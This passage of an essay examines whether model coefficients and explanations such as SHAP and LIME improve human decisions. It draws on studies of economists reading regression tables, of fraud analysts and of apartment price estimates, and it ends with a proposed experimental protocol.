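R_e is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome. R_s is how consistently the person applies her own weights, and G is how well the two weighted sums agree. If R_e is 0.9, R_s is 0.8 and G is 0.6, her achievement is their product, 0.43. If the experimenter tells her the correct weights and G rises to 0.95, her achievement rises to 0.68. Her achievement can't exceed 0.9, however well she knows the weights, because the cues don't predict the outcome any better than that.

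Outcome feedback should eventually teach people the weights too, but they have to work out from single cases how the cues relate to the outcome. Adelman (1981) compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback in tasks whose subject matter gave participants useful hints about how the cues worked, misleading hints or no hints. When it gave no hints, people predicted the outcome better with cognitive feedback, even if the cues predicted it perfectly. So chance variation in single outcomes isn't the only reason outcome feedback works less well.

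These results need not conflict with the apartment experiments, where coefficients did not improve people's estimates, because the two lines of research make different comparisons. Participants in the cue experiments normally see no model output, so the weights are their only access to the model. In the apartment experiments, everyone with a model saw its output, which had already combined the features correctly. Weights can therefore be very useful to someone who would otherwise have no model and still add nothing for someone who already sees its prediction.

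Adelman's finding also comes from people who had only the feedback to rely on. Someone who estimates apartment prices already knows that larger apartments cost more, so she learns less from the weights.

### A correct coefficient and an uncertain case

Even an expert who reads a coefficient correctly can misjudge what it implies for one person. Soyer and Hogarth (2010), in *Econometrics and decision making*, illustrate this with an invented regression. It relates a payoff, Y, to the amount of some costly action, X:

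Y = 0.32 + 1.001 × X + random error

The model is fitted to 1,000 observations, and the standard error of the coefficient is 0.033. That gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.94 to 1.07, so the coefficient is known quite precisely. The random errors are much larger, with a standard deviation of 29.

Suppose one person chooses X = 60 and another chooses X = 50. The first person's payoff will be about 10 higher on average, or between 9.4 and 10.7 allowing for uncertainty about the coefficient. But each payoff also includes its own random error with a standard deviation of 29, so the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √(29² + 29²) ≈ 41. Because the expected advantage of 10 is small compared with 41, the person who chose 60 has only about a 60% chance of getting the higher payoff.

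More data would not help much. With 100,000 observations instead of 1,000, the standard error would shrink to about 0.003, but the random errors would be as large as before and the chance would still be 60%. The coefficient describes an average, while someone deciding how much to spend on X may need to know how often the spending pays off.

### Economists reading regression tables

Soyer and Hogarth tested whether economists take this into account. They invited 3,013 faculty members at economics departments around the world and received 257 completed surveys. Respondents had no time limit and could use calculators or computers. The study was published as *The illusion of predictability* (2012).

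One group of respondents saw a table of the kind economics journals normally use, with the coefficients, their standard errors and R², the share of the variance in Y that the model explains. Another group saw the same table plus a scatter plot of the data and the standard deviation of the errors. The rest saw only the scatter plot. Each display came in two versions, one with an R² of 0.50 and the other with an R² of 0.25 and an error standard deviation of 51.

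The standard table doesn't give the standard deviation of the errors, but readers could calculate it. In the first version, Y has a standard deviation of 40.78 and R² is 0.50, so the standard deviation of the errors is 40.78 × √(1 − 0.50) ≈ 29. Soyer and Hogarth found that fewer than one in ten of the linear regression papers they surveyed in four leading economics journals reported this statistic.

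Respondents first gave the smallest X that would make a positive payoff 95% likely. To get this, X has to be large enough to outweigh a bad random error:

X = (1.645 × 29 − 0.32) / 1.001 ≈ 47

The second question asked what value of X would give someone a 95% chance of a higher payoff than a person with X = 0. The answer is about 67, which accounts for random variation in both people's payoffs. The third question asked for the probability that someone with X = 1 gets a payoff above the lower end of the coefficient's confidence interval. The answer is only about 51%, because the random error is much larger than the effect of X = 1.

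| Mistaken answers (R² of 0.50 / 0.25) | Standard table | Table, scatter plot and size of errors | Scatter plot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| An X below 10 makes a positive payoff 95% likely | 72% / 67% | 61% / 41% | 3% / 7% |
| An X below 10 gives a 95% chance of beating someone with X = 0 | 68% / 70% | 67% / 47% | 3% / 15% |
| Someone with X = 1 has over an 80% chance of exceeding the interval's lower end | 60% / 63% | 63% / 49% | 9% / 7% |

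Most economists who saw the standard table treated the coefficient's uncertainty as the only uncertainty. They made this mistake about equally often in both versions, although the errors were nearly twice as large in the second. Adding the scatter plot and the standard deviation helped somewhat in the second version, but showing the plot without the table helped far more.

A fourth question was how likely someone with X = 1 is to get a payoff above the coefficient itself. In each group, between 84% and 93% correctly said about 50%, but they may still have had the same misunderstanding. Someone who ignored the random errors and considered only the coefficient's confidence interval would also have said 50%, because the estimate is in the middle of that interval.

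The difference between the last two columns is unusually direct evidence that seeing coefficients can make people's answers worse. Both groups had the same scatter plot, and the group that also had the regression statistics did much worse. They presumably calculated from the table and paid little attention to the plot. The plot-only group took less time, but many of them complained that they couldn't answer properly without the coefficients. As in the food experiments, people's opinion of a display was a poor guide to how well they did with it.

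Seniority and frequent use of regression made no clear difference. Soyer and Hogarth counted 35% of everyone who had seen a table as answering correctly, compared with 51% of econometricians and 64% of statisticians, though there were only 11 statisticians. Like the AI practitioners who struggled with logistic coefficients, these economists had technical training that didn't carry over to the question.

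Only 9% of the people invited completed the survey, so the exact percentages may not apply to economists in general. People who opened the plot-only version were also slightly more likely to finish it, which could have affected the comparison but seems unlikely to explain a fall in mistakes from 61% to 3%. A more important limitation is that the choice was hypothetical, so respondents had nothing at stake.

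### Confidence intervals and willingness to pay

The same confusion arises when people read about medical or educational treatments. In a trial with a treatment group and a control group, the average effect of the treatment is the coefficient of a yes-or-no feature. Researchers usually report it with a confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty about the average. A prediction interval describes the spread of individual outcomes. With 100 people in a group, it is about ten times as wide as the confidence interval for the group's mean.

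*How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020) compares 95% confidence intervals with 95% prediction intervals. People who saw confidence intervals overestimated the effect of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it than people who saw prediction intervals. In a second experiment, rescaling the axis of the confidence-interval chart reduced the error, but less than prediction intervals or an animation of individual outcomes did.

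Experts also make this mistake. Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) describe three preregistered, randomized experiments in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, in which participants saw the same scientific findings displayed in different ways. They report that emphasizing the precision of an estimate over the spread of outcomes can cause sizable misperceptions, even among experts. Two of the researchers, Goldstein and Hofman, also worked on the apartment experiments.

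Publishing the size of the errors next to the coefficients would give readers the information they need, but Soyer and Hogarth's results suggest that many wouldn't use it. Around half of the economists who saw both the standard deviation and a scatter plot still answered as if individual outcomes hardly varied.

### Fraud analysts and the choice of baseline

Studies with professionals have mostly tested weights that explain a complex model's output for a single case. In a study by Lundberg and colleagues, five anesthesiologists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during recorded surgeries better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than without them. But Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that nobody saw the prediction without the explanation. The prediction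 alone could have produced the whole improvement.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem in an experiment on payment fraud. Three professional analysts reviewed real transactions from an online retailer and accepted or declined each one. In the first stage they saw only the transaction data, in the second they also saw a fraud score from the retailer's model, and in the third they also saw an explanation of the score. Each explanation listed six features with their contributions to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter (a method for models made of decision trees), with 300 transactions for each method. The first two stages had 200 transactions each.

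| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

Analysts were 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, but 2 to 6 points less accurate than with no model. Neither difference was statistically significant. The first comparison is relevant to a company that already shows its analysts a score, and the second to a company deciding whether to show them any model output.

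The researchers also chose the transactions so that half were fraudulent, far above the usual rate. The analysts accepted about three quarters of the payments at every stage, as they might with ordinary transactions, and so missed most of the frauds.

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They used 500 new transactions for each type of display, with the actual fraud rate of 15%. Analysts could also pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they can at work. One control display listed random features, and another listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

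### Measuring mistakes in dollars

The new experiment also measured mistakes by their cost, because accuracy treats every mistake alike. The main measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would earn:

regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments declined + 3 × value of frauds accepted) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

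The researchers chose the multipliers after analyzing the data and talking to the analysts. A legitimate $100 purchase is worth $400, because the customer is likely to return and spend another $300. Declining it costs $80 on average, since there is a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing the later $300. Accepting a $100 fraud costs $300, which includes penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud.

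| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Dollar regret | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
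| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate, though it didn't significantly reduce regret. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve any measure, and the two tree-based methods significantly slowed the analysts down. Analysts performed about as well with random or irrelevant features as with genuine explanations. They nevertheless felt surer of their decisions with genuine explanations. With LIME, they said they were sure 36% of the time, compared with 24% with the score alone.

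LIME had the highest accuracy in the table and the highest regret. The differences could be due to chance, but they show how the two measures can conflict. An analyst who accepted every payment would be 85% accurate, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. If frauds and legitimate payments have the same average value, her regret would be 0.15 × 3 / (0.85 × 4) ≈ 13%, which is also higher than any regret listed.

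The results also depend on the fraud rate. We can estimate how much by recalculating them for a fraud rate of 15%, using the error rates from the first experiment. This assumes that the analysts' rate of each kind of mistake would stay the same when fraud is less common, and that frauds and legitimate payments have the same average value.

| First experiment | Accuracy at 50% fraud (as reported) | Accuracy at 15% fraud (recalculated) | Dollar regret at 15% fraud (recalculated) |
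|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |

At a fraud rate of 50%, analysts were most accurate with the data alone. At 15%, the same error rates make them more accurate with any of the explanations than with the data alone, because with explanations they declined fewer legitimate payments, which are more common at this rate. LIME and SHAP are about equal to the data alone when measured by regret. The analysts' behavior is the same in all three columns, so a researcher could report that explanations hurt, helped or made no difference, depending on which column they chose.

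The fraud rate doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the score still lowers accuracy in the recalculated figures but raised it in the second experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues also changed the options and the sample size, and the analysts had more practice by then, so it isn't clear which change reversed the effect.

Neither experiment gives good evidence that explanations improve on a score alone, so their results also differ less than the second paper suggests. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran that study, report that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

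The second experiment also doesn't rule out a real effect, good or bad. With 500 transactions and a fraud rate of 15%, each display had only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and about 39% with the genuine explanations. A drop that large would matter to a retailer, but with so few frauds it could easily be due to chance.

The order of the displays is another weakness. The analysts saw data-only cases first, then the score, then the explanations, with random and irrelevant features last. They may have become quicker at ignoring explanations by the end, which would make the useless ones look better than they are. With three analysts, it also isn't possible to tell how much the results depend on these particular people, although they were the only ones doing this job.

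Neither the score nor its explanation helped the analysts catch more fraud, plausibly because the analysts mostly see the cases where the model is least certain. The retailer's system automatically accepts payments that score below 500 and declines those above 617, so most of the cases they review fall in between. Amarasinghe and colleagues also suspect that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts. If so, a list of those signals gives the analysts more to read but no new information.

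### What a meta-analysis can show about coefficients

Studies with so few participants can be more informative when combined. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a preregistered meta-analysis of over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which would be 2.3 points if individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points.

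The losses appeared in decision tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. The combination of people and AI also tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better. The apartment experiments fit this pattern, at least for ordinary apartments. But these comparisons are between experiments that may also have differed in their participants, tasks and displays, so they don't establish why some combinations lose.

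A designer deciding whether to show coefficients needs to compare people who see them with people who see only the AI's answers, so the average is of little help. For example, an AI might be right 90% of the time, people who see only its answers 80%, and people who also see its coefficients 85%. The coefficients would have improved accuracy by 5 percentage points, but the second group would still be a loss under Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison because it did worse than the AI alone. A combination could also beat both the person alone and the AI alone without the coefficients contributing anything.

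*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) comes closer to the right comparison, though it studies explanations in general. It used AI systems about as accurate as people, so each could correct the other's mistakes. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, leaving little net improvement. A small average effect can therefore hide two larger, opposite effects, whose balance depends on how often the AI is wrong.

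Even a meta-analysis restricted to explanations would have to treat coefficients separately, because averaging them with other explanations could hide differences in their effects. In the hotel-review study, the word list and LIME's highlights both came from linear surrogates of the same network, but only the list made people better at editing.

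## When coefficients should improve a decision

In a decision task, people can normally see the model's output, so being able to predict it doesn't help in itself. Coefficients can improve a decision only by helping someone judge when to depart from the output and by how much. Whether coefficients can help with this depends on what the person knows that the output doesn't already reflect.

### When copying the output is best

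Suppose a participant sees an apartment's features and the model's output, and knows nothing else about the price. If the output has the smallest expected error of any estimate based on those features, she should copy it. The coefficients explain how the model arrived at the output, but they don't change what she should answer.

Let x be the features, a the true price and k anything else the participant knows. If k adds no information about the price beyond x, then P(a | x, k) = P(a | x), and the best estimate given x is also the best given x and k. For decision error, which is an absolute distance, the best estimate is the median price of apartments with those features; for squared error, it is the mean.

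The ordinary apartments came close to this situation because participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. A participant could have reduced her simulation error to zero without gaining any reason to change her own price estimates.

Copying the model's output is no longer best if the participant knows something relevant that isn't among the model's inputs, such as that the windows face a brick wall. She doesn't need coefficients to use this knowledge, because a list of the inputs is enough to show that the view was left out.

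Following the model's output also stops being the best choice if the model uses its features poorly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that their apartment models, even the one that uses the number of bedrooms, don't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Someone who recognizes that $350,000 per bathroom is wrong for a particular apartment can improve on the model's prediction.

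### Correcting the price of a one-bedroom apartment

For apartment 12, the invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, the two-feature formula gives $1,516,000, of which $700,000 is for the two extra bathrooms. Suppose a reader thinks that each is worth only $50,000 in a one-bedroom apartment. She should take off the difference:

corrected estimate = $1,516,000 − 2 × ($350,000 − $50,000) = $916,000

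| Step | With coefficients | Without coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the three bathrooms | From the list of features | From the list of features |
| Value each extra bathroom at $50,000 | From her own knowledge | From her own knowledge |
| Find out what the model added for each | Read off $350,000 | Infer it from earlier outputs |
| Take off the difference | $600,000 | As accurate as the inference |

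A black-box user could instead notice that $1.5 million is absurd for a one-bedroom apartment of this size and replace it with her own figure. One training apartment with one bedroom, one bathroom and 750 square feet sold for $849,000. Adding $100,000 for the extra bathrooms gives $949,000, close to the corrected estimate. But a single sale is weak evidence, since two other training apartments, each with one bedroom, one bathroom and 550 square feet, sold for $650,000 and $824,000. A reader who has the coefficient can keep the rest of the model's estimate, which draws on many sales, and change only the part she disputes.

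A very careful black-box user could even work out the bathroom coefficient. During training, the screen showed $0.6 million for a one-bathroom apartment of 550 square feet and $1.2 million for one of 1,150, which implies $1,000 per square foot. At that rate, a one-bathroom apartment of 1,300 square feet would come to $1.35 million. The screen showed $1.7 million for a two-bathroom apartment of that size, so the second bathroom added $350,000. Coefficients here mainly save the user this work, which few participants could have done in their heads.

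Whether the correction helps depends on how accurate the reader's $50,000 is. If an extra bathroom really adds v dollars and the rest of the estimate is right, following the model gives an error of 2 × |350,000 − v| and correcting it gives 2 × |50,000 − v|, so she does better by correcting if v is below $200,000. Apartment 11, which had one extra bathroom, is a small check. The same correction lowers the two-feature model's estimate from $1,190,000 to $890,000. The apartment sold for $649,000, so the error falls from $541,000 to $241,000.

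She also has to know when to keep the model's estimate. If one apartment in a hundred is like apartment 12 and she reduces the error on each by $600,000, her average error falls by $6,000. But if she also changes the estimates for one ordinary apartment in ten and makes each $100,000 worse, that adds about $10,000 to her average error, leaving it about $4,000 higher than if she had copied every output.

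### Separating the task, the model and its errors

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, prove a version of this argument for classification, where the answer is a category such as "yes" or "no". They define three functions of a case X:

- The **task boundary**, f(X), is the true answer.
- The **model boundary**, g(X), is the model's answer.
- The **model error**, z(X), is 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X) and 0 if they are equal.

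A prediction task measures how well a person approximates the model's function, g, and a decision task measures how well she approximates the true function, f. If the question is yes-or-no and she can see the model's answer, knowing whether the model is wrong (z) is as good as knowing f, because she can keep the model's answer when it is right and reverse it when it is wrong.

Their first theorem is that an explanation derived from g can improve a person's approximation of g when the model's answer is hidden. Their second is that when the answer is visible, such an explanation can't improve her approximation of f or z any further unless she has intuitions about the task. The explanation contains information only about g, and they assume that g(X) is already the best answer g can give. So a person without such intuitions can't use the explanation to outperform the model.

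Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts articles by topic without understanding human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string with sports. That helps it predict the model's output, but it cannot tell whether the association is correct.

A person with intuitions about the task can use an explanation to check whether the model uses the right information (relevance) and whether it uses that information in the right way (mechanism). For example, they might object on relevance if a two-feature apartment model ignores the number of bedrooms, and on mechanism if a model adds $350,000 to the price of a one-bedroom apartment for a third bathroom.

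In an experiment, 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, given the person's age and education, a simulated model's answer and the feature that supposedly mattered most to it. When the features were labeled only "A" and "B", people followed the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% when they could see the real labels. Chen and colleagues then looked at the 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both:

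| Model's answer | Feature highlighted | Followed the model |
|---|---|---|
| What education would suggest | Education | 90.7% |
| What education would suggest | Age | 83.6% |
| The opposite | Education | 22.1% |
| The opposite | Age | 25.0% |

When the answer agreed with people's expectations, highlighting the expected feature made them 7 percentage points more likely to follow it (p = 0.017). By comparison, they were around 60 to 70 points more likely to follow an answer that agreed with their expectations than one that didn't. People mostly seem to have compared the answer with their own judgment, which they could have done without an explanation. The researchers measured agreement with the model, not accuracy, so the experiment shows that intuitions affect whether people believe the model, but not that intuitions improve decisions.

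### What the participant has been told

Whether someone should have departed from the model also depends on the information she had. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, define a decision problem by five components. With the symbols changed slightly to fit the apartment example, they are:

- the **state** s, which is unknown when the participant decides, such as the sale price
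- the **signal** v, which is the information she sees about the case
- the **data-generating model** π(v, s), which gives the probability of each combination of signal and state
- the **decisions** d that she can choose from
- the **scoring rule** S(d, s), which gives the score for each decision in each state

The best decision, d*, is the one with the highest expected score given the signal:

d* = the d that maximizes E[S(d, s) | v]

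We judge a decision by the information available when it was made, not by how it turned out. Taking an umbrella when rain is very likely is a good decision even if it stays dry.

Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment can show participants' decisions to be flawed only if it gives participants enough information to work out d* in principle. They reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of those 39 studies met this standard in at least one condition.

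Apartment 12 meets it poorly. None of the ten training apartments had one bedroom and more than one bathroom. Only two had two bathrooms, and both sold for more than the model's output ($2.9 million against $2.43 million, and $2.0 million against $1.74 million). A participant who relied on these examples alone had more reason to raise the $1.5 million than to lower it. The reason to lower it comes from knowing how people use their homes. Most adults presumably know this, but the experimenters neither taught nor measured it. So when people with clear models stayed close to $1.5 million, they may have failed to use what they knew, or they may have had no firm idea what an extra bathroom is worth.

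If the problem is well defined, the experimenter can ask where a participant lost accuracy. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss, which might look like this for apartment 12:

- **Prior loss:** she starts with a mistaken idea of how reliable the model is.
- **Receiver loss:** she overlooks the third bathroom.
- **Updating loss:** she notices it but doesn't lower her expectation of the price enough.
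- **Optimization loss:** she expects a price of $916,000 but enters $1.3 million.

Misunderstanding the task can add to any of these losses. Coefficients could plausibly reduce updating loss by showing how much the model added for the bathrooms, but increase receiver loss by drawing attention away from the bathrooms. An experiment that measured only decision error might then find no effect.

### What coefficients are worth to an ideal user

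To find out how much a piece of information could improve decisions at best, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal user. She knows the data-generating model and always chooses the decision with the highest expected score. If V is the information she sees and u(d, s) is the score, her expected performance is:

R_V = E_v [ max_d E[ u(d, s) | V = v ] ]

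For each signal she might see, she picks the decision with the highest expected score, and R_V is the average of these scores over all signals. The value of V is R_V − R_∅, where R_∅ is the highest expected score she can get without a signal.

One of the paper's examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and leaving the patient alone scores 0.5. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. Without further information, a biopsy has an expected score of 0.4, so the doctor should leave everyone alone and score 0.5. Now suppose a scan divides the patients into two equal groups, of whom 70% and 10% have the disease. She should order biopsies only for the high-risk group, which gives an expected score of (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6, so the scan improves her expected score by 0.1.

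Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from the features and the output adds nothing to this:

R(features, output, explanation) = R(features, output)

An explanation of this kind can only rearrange information that the ideal user already has. In the biopsy example, a chart that shows how the scan led to a risk score leaves every patient in the same group, so the best possible average is still 0.6. A fixed list of coefficients is the same for every patient, so it can't help distinguish one from another either.

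An ideal user who sees all of the model's inputs needs neither its coefficients nor its output, because she already knows what those inputs imply. The theorem still allows coefficients to help real people, but only with things an ideal user would do unaided.

This also qualifies the idea that coefficients help people who know something the model lacks. Coefficients are most useful when that knowledge is partial. An ideal user who knows about the odd layout of apartment 12 also knows what such apartments sell for. An experienced broker might come close, saying "about $900,000" without looking at the model. The reader who values an extra bathroom at $50,000 knows only a difference in price, and she can't turn it into a price until she knows how much the model has already added for the bathroom.

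Guo and colleagues describe other people who might benefit from an explanation. A person who extracts too little information from the features may find the explanation easier to use. Another person may have sound beliefs but choose poorly, and an explanation could help her judge whether the model's output is right. But someone who knows nothing about how the features or the outputs relate to the truth cannot assess either, much like the alien that Chen and colleagues describe.

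Researchers have to measure how much people actually gain. Guo and colleagues define the behavioral value of an explanation as people's average score with it minus their average score without it. They reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlights from LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). Random highlights raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), so most of the gain from LIME may not have depended on the weights.

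They also compare how well an ideal user could do with the features to how well she could do knowing only people's unaided decisions. The difference is the information people left unused. A second reanalysis may explain why explanations changed accuracy by only −2 to +1 points in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations contained almost no information that people's own answers didn't already reflect.

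Other information may be more useful than coefficients. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how accurate the model is in similar cases, such as hotel reviews where "Chicago" is an important word. In the apartment example, the reader could be told that the model tends to overprice one-bedroom apartments with several bathrooms, instead of having to discover this herself.

### Coefficients that look wrong but aren't

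A reader who corrects a coefficient can also make a good estimate worse. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best possible linear model may give a large weight to a feature with no statistical relationship to the outcome. The model uses such features, called suppressor variables, to remove irrelevant variation from other features.

In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that normal pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and that the risk of disease depends only on the excess:

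excess = pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

A 40-year-old with a pressure of 140 has an excess of 20, and an 80-year-old with the same pressure has an excess of 0. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might object to the negative coefficient on age and ignore that term. She would then treat the two patients alike, although only the 40-year-old has unusually high pressure.

Her knowledge is correct, but it concerns age on its own, whereas the coefficient holds blood pressure fixed. Similarly, the reader of the apartment model shouldn't reject the coefficient just because she knows that few buyers would pay $350,000 for a bathroom. In ordinary apartments, the number of bathrooms may also stand in for other qualities that buyers pay for. To reject the coefficient, she needs a reason specific to apartments with more bathrooms than their residents could use.

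### Audit, appeal and learning

People also want coefficients for reasons other than estimating a price. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes an employee who has to decide whether a loan model relied on an illegal attribute such as gender, and a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention field workers who apply a decision rule themselves. If the job is to reproduce the rule's output, a prediction task directly measures how well people do it. A score based on how well people estimate repayment or prices would miss all of these uses.

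Guo and colleagues reply that any use can be treated as a decision task if there is a true state and the user is uncertain about it. For the employee, the state is whether the model relied on gender, the decision is whether to report it, and the score reflects how harmful false alarms and missed violations are. For a developer fixing a model, Guo and colleagues take the true labels of new cases as the state, the revised model as the decision, and its accuracy as the score.

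In such tasks, coefficients can help even an ideal user. Two loan models might give the same applicant a 62% chance of repaying, one with a coefficient for gender and the other without. The user needs the coefficients to tell which model was used, because the applicant's details and the output are the same for both. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the features and output determine the explanation, while in this case the explanation also depends on the model.

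Auditors still have to decide what they are looking for. Haufe and colleagues warn that a high weight on a protected attribute may only mean that the model is removing its influence from other features. For example, a test might understate women's ability by 5 points, though men and women are equally able on average. A model that predicts ability as the test score plus 5 points for women has a coefficient for gender, but its average output is the same for both groups. Without that coefficient, women's outputs would be 5 points lower. An auditor can tell from the coefficients whether the formula contains gender, but also needs data on the people it assesses to tell whether it disadvantages women.

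The relevant test for the rejected applicant is an editing task, scored by whether the new application succeeds. If she is appealing because the lender recorded her income incorrectly, she can use the coefficient to work out whether correcting it could change the result. But like the borrowers who ask for higher credit limits, she could improve the model's output without becoming better able to repay. If her aim is to repay the loan, the experimenter would have to measure repayment.

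Learning is harder to measure because its benefits come later. Chen and colleagues give the example of fake hotel reviews, in which the word "Chicago" was a warning sign, partly because people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighborhood. A reader who learns this from an explanation may judge later reviews better without the model. An experiment that always shows the model's output would miss much of that benefit. A later test without the model could detect it, along with false lessons such as the belief that old age protects against disease because its coefficient is negative.

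Some reasons for publishing coefficients fall outside this framework. Someone may feel entitled to know how a model assessed her even if knowing wouldn't change what she does. People may also be more willing to adopt a model they can inspect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that wider adoption could improve decisions overall, since having any of their models was better than having none for ordinary apartments. An experiment that assigns everyone a model can't measure that benefit.

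## How to design a study that compares the tasks

No experiment described so far used a prediction task, an editing task and a decision task with the same model. The protocol below uses all three with the two-feature apartment model. It takes most of its parts from the published experiments, but changes those that made the results hard to interpret.

### The model and the market

Participants see apartments in an invented town, along with the usual model:

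output = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The experimenter generates the sale prices from a rule that differs from the model in one way:

price = output − $300,000 × (bathrooms beyond the number of bedrooms) + random error

A second bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment therefore adds only $50,000 to the price, while the model adds $350,000. The random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $125,000, so prices differ from the rule by about $100,000 on average.

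The instructions tell all participants that buyers pay about $50,000 for a bathroom beyond the number of bedrooms, but not whether the model accounts for this. This partial knowledge should make the coefficients useful, because someone who sees the $350,000 coefficient for bathrooms can work out that the output is $300,000 too high.

If the experimenter generates the prices, every apartment has a true price, including unusual ones, and the experimenter knows exactly how well an ideal user could do. But the study then tests coefficients under favorable conditions, where the model has one large flaw and people know the fact that exposes it. If coefficients help here, a second study should test whether they still help with real sales and no hint about the flaw.

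### Tasks and groups

| Task | Question | Groups | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What will the model's output be? | Output only; output with coefficients | Distance from the output |
| Editing | Which single change would bring the output to a target price? | Output only; output with coefficients | Distance from the target |
| Decision | What did the apartment sell for? | No model; output only; output with coefficients | Distance from the sale price |

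Each person does only one task, so guessing the model's output can't anchor a later price estimate. After people sign up, a computer randomly assigns them to one of seven groups. Nofshin and colleagues instead ran each task as a separate experiment on the recruitment site Prolific, so different kinds of people may have ended up in each. The groups here also receive the same pay and see the same apartments and background information, unlike those in the food study.

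The main comparison within each task is between output only and output with coefficients. The no-model group shows whether the output helps. An eighth group could guess each output before estimating the price. Comparing this group with the ordinary decision group would measure how much the prediction question affects decisions, which nobody has yet done.

### Choosing and ordering the apartments

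Participants train on ten apartments with their sale prices. All groups except the no-model group also see the model's outputs for these apartments. Participants then answer questions about 20 new apartments without learning the sale prices. The prediction groups don't see the model's outputs for these 20 either.

All groups see the same apartments, and any outputs displayed are the same across groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided drawing different apartments for each person because that would have added noise. But if everyone sees the same 20 apartments, the result may depend on the peculiarities of those apartments. Arora and colleagues reduced this risk by dividing people into five cohorts with different test reviews. The protocol likewise uses five sets of 20 apartments and assigns each set to the same number of people in each group.

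A small set of apartments can be unrepresentative by chance. To prevent this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of ten apartments and sorted the model's errors within each set by size. They averaged the largest errors across all the sets, then the second largest, and so on, and chose apartments whose errors matched these averages. The same procedure works with generated prices.

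In each set, 16 apartments are ordinary and four have one more bathroom than bedrooms. With only one or two unusual apartments, the results would depend too much on the details of those apartments. But a 20% share is probably far higher than in ordinary use, and it makes departing from the model look more valuable than it usually is. Someone who copies every model output has an average error of about $100,000 on ordinary apartments and $300,000 on unusual ones, or $140,000 overall. An ideal user's average error is $100,000 on both. If only one apartment in a hundred were unusual, copying would give an average error of $102,000, only $2,000 more than the ideal user's. Researchers should therefore report the average error for each kind of apartment separately and weight the two by their shares in the setting they care about.

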